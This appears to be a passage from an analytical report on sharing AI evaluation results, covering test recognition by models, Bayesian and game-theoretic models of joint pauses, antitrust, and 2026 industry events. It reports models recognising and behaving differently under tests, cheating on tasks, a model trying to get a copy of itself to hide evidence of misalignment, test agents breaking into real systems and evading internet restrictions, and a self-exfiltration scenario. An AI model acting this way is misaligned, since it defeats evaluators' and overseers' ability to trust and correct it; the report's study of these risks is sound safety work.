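Evaluators noticed the problem well before these studies. Li and colleagues recall that Claude 3 Opus wrote in 2024 that someone might have inserted a sentence to test it. In 2025 Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of some test runs. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic later that year withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often showed that it recognised them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions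 an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment for this reason. More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition made it modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic also suggested a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse in real life. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found effects that seemed only modest, and the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review report effects of different sizes.

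Uncertainty about recognition matters most when a model passes a safety test. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that a model would help its users commit serious crimes. A safe model always passes. A dangerous one fails 90% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but always passes if it does. If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the probability of danger to

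(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, it passes in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of cases. A pass then lowers the probability only to

(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) = 12%.

So if A assumes that the model never recognises the test, and R assumes that a dangerous model would recognise it half the time, then after reading the same report R will put the probability that the model is dangerous about five times as high as A does.

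### When everyone believes a wrong result

People can know only what is true, so a wrong result gives them common belief at most. If a test seems to show that a model has a property it lacks, A, B and R can't have common knowledge that the model has that property, however openly they learned the result. They can still have common knowledge of the report and the score.

SWE-bench Pro shows how such a belief can spread and then lose support. OpenAI publicly recommended the benchmark in February. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also began tracking it, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. But one day after OpenAI's recommendation, a forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the choice. In the discussion, a person who had audited the whole set wrote that they had reported its faults to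 the maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI eventually published its own audit and withdrew the recommendation.

Before that, B could have read the forum post and stopped trusting the scores without knowing whether R still trusted them. If R did, B would have had to plan for decisions based on a measure that B knew was faulty. A private correction can leave people in this position, as happens to the children when their father takes them aside one by one. If the organisation that made the recommendation retracts it publicly, everyone who relied on it is much more likely to hear of the retraction and to have reason to expect that the others did too.

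### Why shared estimates should converge

In the safety test example, A put the probability of danger at 2.4% and R put it at 12%. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates of how likely something is are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. Under Aumann's assumptions, A and R therefore can't tell each other their estimates and agree to differ.

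His proof starts from the assumption that A's estimate of the probability of danger is a, R's is r, and both estimates are common knowledge. Then some public event M has occurred, and whenever M occurs, A's estimate is a and R's is r. A's information divides M into separate cases, and A's estimate is a in each one. The probability of danger given M is an average over these cases, so it must also be a. The same argument with R's information shows that it must be r, so a and r are equal.

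It isn't enough for A and R to know each other's estimates. Suppose A has built four versions of a model, and one of them is running on its servers. Each is equally likely to be the one. Versions 1 and 4 have passed T, and versions 2 and 3 haven't. A's safety team can tell only whether the running version is early (1 or 2) or late (3 or 4), and R's test can recognise only version 4. All this is common knowledge. Their estimates of the chance that the running version has passed T are as follows:

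| Version running | Has it passed T? | A's estimate | R's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |

In fact, version 1 is running. A knows that R's estimate is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 for either early version. R knows that A's estimate is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every case. So each knows the other's estimate, and they still disagree.

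But R's estimate isn't common knowledge. R can't rule out that version 3 is running. If it were, A couldn't rule out version 4, and under version 4 R would be certain that the model had passed T. So R doesn't know that A knows R's estimate.

Now R announces that its estimate is 1/3. A already knew this, and both had already ruled out version 4, but the announcement makes it common knowledge that version 4 isn't running. If version 3 were running, A would now know it, because it is the only late version left, and A's estimate would fall to zero. Instead, A announces that its estimate is still 1/2. R can then rule out version 3, which leaves versions 1 and 2, so R's estimate also rises to 1/2. As at the barbecue, announcing something everyone already knew led to a new conclusion. But both still think there is only an even chance that the running version has passed T, when in fact it has.

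The result doesn't depend on perfect common knowledge. Monderer and Samet showed that if the two estimates are common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p). If p is 0.95, A and R could disagree by up to 10 percentage points.

### What can keep people apart

If A and R continue to disagree openly about a risk, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. This narrows down the possible causes:

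- They may not believe each other's stated estimates. A high estimate could delay A's release, so R may suspect A of understating the danger even if A is being honest.
- They may be estimating different things. OpenAI and ARC Prize both know that Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%, and they disagree about which conditions a test should use. More evidence about Astra wouldn't settle this.
- They may have started from different probabilities. If A had begun with a 5% chance of danger instead of 20%, and had agreed with R that a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, a pass would have left A at 2.8% and R at 12%.
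- They may not know how the other gets its information. R could learn from A's unchanged estimate only because R knew exactly which versions A could tell apart. It may lack this knowledge if A has redacted the evidence.
- One of them may be reasoning badly, or the other may think so.

If A and R disagree because each has seen something the other hasn't, the theorem implies that exchanging estimates should eventually bring them to agreement, provided the other assumptions hold. They may never need to show each other the evidence. A developer may say that a regulator would be less worried if it had seen the internal data. The missing data can explain why they disagreed at first, but not why they still disagree after a long and honest exchange of estimates.

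Whether reasonable people must start from the same probabilities is disputed. People have little history to guide them on new kinds of AI risk, so different starting points seem a likely cause of lasting disagreement. In the safety test, A and R both put the chance of danger at 20% at the start but disagreed about how often models recognise tests. Under the theorem, this also counts as starting from different probabilities.

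Some public arguments about risk are about what to do rather than about probabilities. A and R could agree on a probability of 12% and still disagree about whether A should release the model.

### Standards, thresholds and second opinions

A common reporting standard could prevent disagreements caused by people reading different figures under the same name. It could require evaluators to state the software and settings they used, the number of attempts and how they counted cheating. Li and colleagues recommend that developers who report a test's results also report how easily models recognise the test. The World Internet Conference wants governments and other parties to coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review.

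A standard would have to be quite detailed. Even a "SWE-bench Verified score" can mean different things, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a version with 484 of the 500 problems. Measures of recognition would need similar detail, because Li and colleagues found that rankings of models could change depending on which models had produced the records of real use. A standard can also spread a mistake. One written in March might well have required SWE-bench Pro, and everyone would have drawn the same wrong conclusion from its scores.

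Agreeing on a threshold before the test prevents people from choosing the interpretation that suits them afterwards, as long as the agreement also covers scoring. If A, B and R had agreed that T was a time horizon of 50 hours and that cheating counted as failure, Sol's 11.3 hours and the whole interval around it would have been below T. All three could then have common knowledge of the verdict. But the agreement would settle only what counts as passing T. METR's standard rule already counted cheating as failure, and METR still didn't trust the result. The parties could also agree in advance to treat a model as having passed T if reasonable scoring rules put it on different sides of T. This would be safer, though it would sometimes stop a harmless model.

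A second evaluator can find mistakes that the first one missed. OpenAI had two groups review the SWE-bench Pro tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The independent auditor of the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, or about 110 to 175. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. All three indicate a serious problem, so people who disagree about the exact figure can still agree that the benchmark is unreliable.

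Repeating a safety test helps less if the model recognises the second test whenever it recognises the first. In R's calculation, one pass left a 12% chance of danger. If the model's chance of recognising a second test is independent of the first, passing both lowers this to 7%. If it recognises either both tests or neither, as it might if they look alike, two passes still leave an 11% chance. R would do better to ask for a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model did when A's staff used it for ordinary work. OpenAI shared incidents involving Sol with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

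## From commonly known results to joint action

Suppose A, B and R get past all these obstacles and have common knowledge that A's newest model has passed T, which they all take to mean that the model is dangerous. Whether A and B then pause depends on what each stands to gain or lose. Common knowledge would make a joint pause possible in some situations but make no difference in others.

### Two games with different answers

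In the pause game that A and B played by e-mail, a real danger gave them these payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| A continues | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer does best when both pause, so with these numbers it will pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Common knowledge of the danger removes one source of doubt, because neither has to wonder whether the other has heard about it. But both will still continue if each expects the other to.

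Now suppose that a developer that continues while its rival pauses takes the rival's customers, and that this is worth 2:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 2 by continuing and only 1 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and −2 by pausing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore continue and get 0, when they could each have had 1 by pausing. A would still continue even if it knew everything about B's beliefs, at every level. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, credits Robyn Dawes with the point that such dilemmas persist even when everyone fully understands the harm, and argues that AI development is one of them.

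The two games differ only in what a developer gets by continuing while the other pauses. Call this g, and let q be the probability the developer gives to the other's pausing. Pausing is better if

q − 2(1 − q) > gq, which means q > 2/(3 − g).

When g is 0, this is the two-thirds threshold. When g is 0.5, the developer has to be 80% sure, and once g reaches 1, no level of confidence is enough.

The actual size of g is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing alone is worth less than its advocates think, at least for nations. It questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, even if AI systems rapidly built more capable successors, and adds that such rapid progress would make it easier to lose control of them. If racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, a side gains nothing by racing when the other holds back, so racing is no longer always its best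 choice.

An evaluation result can lower g. Suppose E shows that a developer that continues alone has a 10% chance of a disaster, with a payoff of −10, and otherwise gets 2 as before. Its average payoff is now 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, less than the 1 it would get from a joint pause. Each developer could learn this privately and come to prefer a joint pause to continuing alone. If the result were common knowledge, each would also know that the other's preference had changed.

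Penalties can also change the game. Suppose a developer must pay a fine f if it continues after a dangerous result, whatever its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, pausing is then better if q > 2 − f. This gives three cases:

- If the fine is 1 or less, both continue, and common knowledge doesn't help.
- If the fine is between 1 and 2, they are in an assurance game. With a fine of 1.5, for example, each pauses if it is more than 50% sure of the other.
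- If the fine is above 2, each pauses whatever it expects of the other.

Common knowledge among developers therefore matters most when penalties are moderate. If the fine is large enough, the regulator only needs to know the result, and each developer only needs to know that it will have to pay.

Repeating the game might sustain a joint pause without a fine. Suppose A and B make the same choice every year, and A will never pause again if B once breaks a joint pause. B can gain 2 once by breaking the pause, or 1 every year by keeping it, for as long as the game lasts. Keeping the pause gives B more on average if there is always more than a 50% chance of another round. As Dasdan notes, the theorems behind this strategy assume that players are patient, that the game has no end and that everyone can see what the others do. Shared evaluations could help with the last assumption, because B's test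 results might reveal that it had kept training. They can't help if a single year's lead would decide the race.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for joint pauses in 2023. As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops work on similar models, stops deploying them and publishes no related research.
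3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They stop developing and deploying similar models of their own, and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, developers study the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The notice in step 3 could make E common knowledge among the developers if it goes out as a single dated message that names every recipient. Publishing it would extend that common knowledge to R. The end of the pause needs to be announced just as carefully, because if A resumes after meeting its safety thresholds and B only hears a rumour of this, B may think that A has broken the pause.

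Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which Felstead assesses under American competition law:

| Version | What commits the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing but public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to commission tests, give notice and pause | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tests every developer's models and tells them all when one fails | Lower if the tests are objective, but still real |
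| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to restrict output without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A contract to stop developing and supplying models looks like a restriction of output. The mutual auditor doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

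Companies that want to act without a new law can pause voluntarily. This carries almost no legal risk because they haven't agreed to anything, but for the same reason there is no penalty for continuing. Voluntary pausing could work in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would work only if public pressure hurt a company more than continuing helped it. The public can't apply that pressure unless it has seen the evaluation result.

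Felstead proposes three changes that would make agreements safer:

- **An exception for pauses.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees many joint research projects a hearing under the rule of reason, but doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
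- **An exemption for sharing information.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from the most capable AI models.
- **New guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They could issue new ones with a safe harbour for safety research. This would be the quickest change, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and a later administration could take a different view.

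The exemption for sharing information would protect the notice in step 3 but not the pause that follows it. Only the exception for pauses, or a legal duty to pause, would protect both. However, a few large companies could misuse an exception for pauses by citing a supposed safety problem to delay products and keep prices high. Publishing the failed test would make this harder, because outsiders could check whether there was a good reason to pause.

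### Knowing how others would respond

Even with a legal way to pause, A and B may not know what each other would do after a bad result. Mengesha (2026) sees this as the main gap in developers' policies in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies specify when a company must strengthen its own safeguards, but there is "no common knowledge of how major actors would behave" once they reach those points. In a crisis, they might be discussing their responses for the first time.

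Mengesha supports this with experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on climate tipping points. In threshold games like theirs, people contribute to a common fund and all suffer if the total falls short of a threshold. According to Mengesha, cooperation collapses when people are unsure where the threshold lies or how bad the consequences would be, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

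For example, suppose A and B can spend money on preventing the theft of a dangerous model, and each loses 6 if their total spending is too low. If both know that they need to spend 8 in total, and A expects B to spend 4, then A will spend 4 to avoid losing 6. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. Each unit A spends lowers the chance of a theft by one eighth, which saves A 6/8 = 0.75 on average but costs 1, so A spends nothing. B reasons the same way, so the theft is certain. Each would have been better off if both had spent 4, which would have prevented the theft whatever amount was needed.

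Mengesha concludes from the experiments that uncertainty about how others will respond undermines cooperation. But in this example cooperation fails even if A knows exactly what B will do, because the uncertain threshold has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Better knowledge of each other's plans wouldn't solve that, but a better test or a penalty for crossing an agreed line might.

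To make plans visible, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but doesn't go on to improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans in a standard form. Each plan specifies what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside.
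3. The registry compares the plans and points out gaps and overlaps.
4. Exercises and real incidents lead to new scenarios and better plans.

In an assurance game, this could give A and B the confidence they need. But if A files the plan "we will pause once B has paused" and B files the same about A, both can keep their word while neither ever pauses. They would do better to tie their plans to the result itself, so that the evaluator's announcement triggers both pauses at once. A's plan could be "we will pause when the evaluator announces that a model has passed T, provided that B has filed this same plan", and B's could say the same about A.

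In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that files a plan still has reason to break it. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. A large enough bond would work like the fine above. Mengesha acknowledges that without a bond, organisations may file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out.

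Mengesha also allows for restricting access to the plans. The plans can still be common knowledge among the people who have access, but anyone whose decision depends on a plan needs access too. If R can read A's plan and B can't, B is no more confident than before that A will pause.

The registry borrows from older systems. The International Health Regulations require countries to report warning signs by fixed deadlines, so that others hear about them while the signs are still uncertain. Timely reports help ensure that everyone gets the news and knows that the others do. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, which helps people elsewhere agree on how serious one is without arguing about terms.

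AI lacks some of what made those systems workable. Mengesha points out that harms from AI often have no clear boundaries, and that the older systems built trust over decades. The health regulations also show that a formal duty isn't enough, since countries still can't do everything they promised under them. Mengesha would therefore start with national registries or agreements between two countries instead of waiting for a global one.

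### When shared results make a race more dangerous

In the cases so far, more knowledge has at worst made no difference. But when B learns from a result how dangerous A's model is, B also learns how capable it is, and this could make B hurry.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI first. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

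Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%, so a close race is very dangerous when both teams know it is close.

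If each team knows only its own capability, a highly capable team can expect to win and has less reason to cut corners. Disasters then come mostly from races in which both teams are weak. Which situation is worse depends on enmity and on how much capabilities vary. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum:

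| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Making capabilities public roughly doubles the risk in the first two rows. It makes the race safer in the last row, where cutting corners matters more relative to skill and the teams are less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance is always safest, but developers that test their own models can't return to that state.

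The model assumes that the team with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. A number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and more than 99% when m is 50. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, mainly because teams that turn out to be far apart compete less.

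They illustrate this with four historical cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. But information set off the space race in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was only slightly behind. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and no rival raced to match it, while most states that openly lag far behind the nuclear powers haven't tried to catch up. Each case fits one combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private), so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

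The prediction that distant laggards give up may be too optimistic. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of maximum private risk. The experiment tested whether their choices depended mainly on the risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a report that A is ahead could make B less careful.

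These models are a serious argument against publishing capability scores alone, but a much weaker one against publishing a result as part of an agreement to pause, because they assume the teams make no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could keep teams out of a race to the bottom, and they note that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. An evaluator could also reduce the harm by publishing the verdict on T and the state of A's safeguards but omitting details that help B judge exactly how far behind it is.

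### When people rely too much on a public result

Public information can also do harm without a race. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who want to match their actions both to the facts and to what others do. Suppose developers are deciding how cautious to be. Each has a private estimate of the danger, based on its own tests, and all see the same published score. The score is a better guide than a private estimate to what the others will do, because they see it too. Each developer therefore gives the score more weight than its accuracy justifies, and if it is wrong, they all make the same mistake.

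Let r be the weight that people put on matching one another, α the precision of the public score and β the precision of each private estimate. Precision here means one divided by the variance of the errors. The weight people give to the public score is

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If the score and the private estimates are equally precise, the evidence alone would justify giving the score a weight of 50%, but people give it 80% when r is 0.75.

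Whether this does harm depends on how precise the score is. With r at 0.75, a public score one eighth as precise as the private estimates makes people's average squared error a third larger than if no score were published. A score half as precise leaves the error unchanged, and an equally precise one reduces it by 32%. Morris and Shin give examples of officials who took such risks seriously, such as those in Australia, who moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile.

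However, Svensson (2006) argues in *Social Value of Public Information* that the model supports transparency except in very special circumstances. The model's formulas support this. A small improvement in public information does harm only if people care more about matching one another than about the facts, and if their private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information. If the two are equally precise, people are always better off with the public information. Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, called his comment an important contribution that opened a debate about how much the effect matters in practice.

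Morris and Shin's warning applies better to a flawed benchmark that specialists privately distrust than to a score for A's unreleased model. B knows little about that model, so even a rough published score is likely to improve B's judgement. Morris and Shin's economic model also treats matching one another's actions as worthless to society, since whatever one person gains by it another loses. Matching is the whole purpose of a joint pause, so their model overstates the harm of relying on a public result in that case.

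### Pauses and promises in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most capable models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed, that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. The paper describes a company's problem much as the payoff tables do. A company that stops alone may fall years behind its rivals without making anyone safer.

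The statements don't show which game the companies are in, because a company would call for a joint slowdown in either one. In an assurance game it would want to join the slowdown, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would gain most if its rivals slowed down and it didn't. Accepting burdensome checks is better evidence than calling for a slowdown. The companies have made some progress on this, with the access Anthropic gave METR in October and the narrower agreements OpenAI signed in November.

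The calls did have a public basis, since everyone in the industry could by then read the reports on the break-in at Hugging Face, and a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on it the same month. But nobody had agreed beforehand what such an incident should lead to. The information also came late. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

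OpenAI and Anthropic paused work separately. On 18 August, eight days before the outside investigators published their report, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Each company responded mainly to its own incidents, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Gray Swan's December ranking included a newer OpenAI model, which suggests that OpenAI has since resumed at least some of this work.

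Such pauses can happen even in a prisoner's dilemma if continuing has become too dangerous or embarrassing for the company itself. They are therefore weak evidence about whether A would pause because of a result about B's model.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. This condition protects Anthropic from the worst outcome in both tables, which is to pause alone and fall behind. But if every developer adopted the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when danger is greatest in the race models. Rivals would also need to know how Anthropic measured its lead before they could predict whether it would pause.

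Governments also acted in September, but not on a shared evaluation result. The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. A few days earlier, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help the two governments learn of the same incident, but developers would know of it only if one of the governments told them.

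None of these arrangements specifies a result that would make several companies pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. For AI companies, they propose only that each one publish who inside it can stop a model, who outside it checks that decision and how long the checks take. A company could do this on its own without slowing down, so it wouldn't risk the loss that comes from pausing alone.

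Amodei considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely, and says that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have verified each other's compliance before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites to check that each side was keeping its word.
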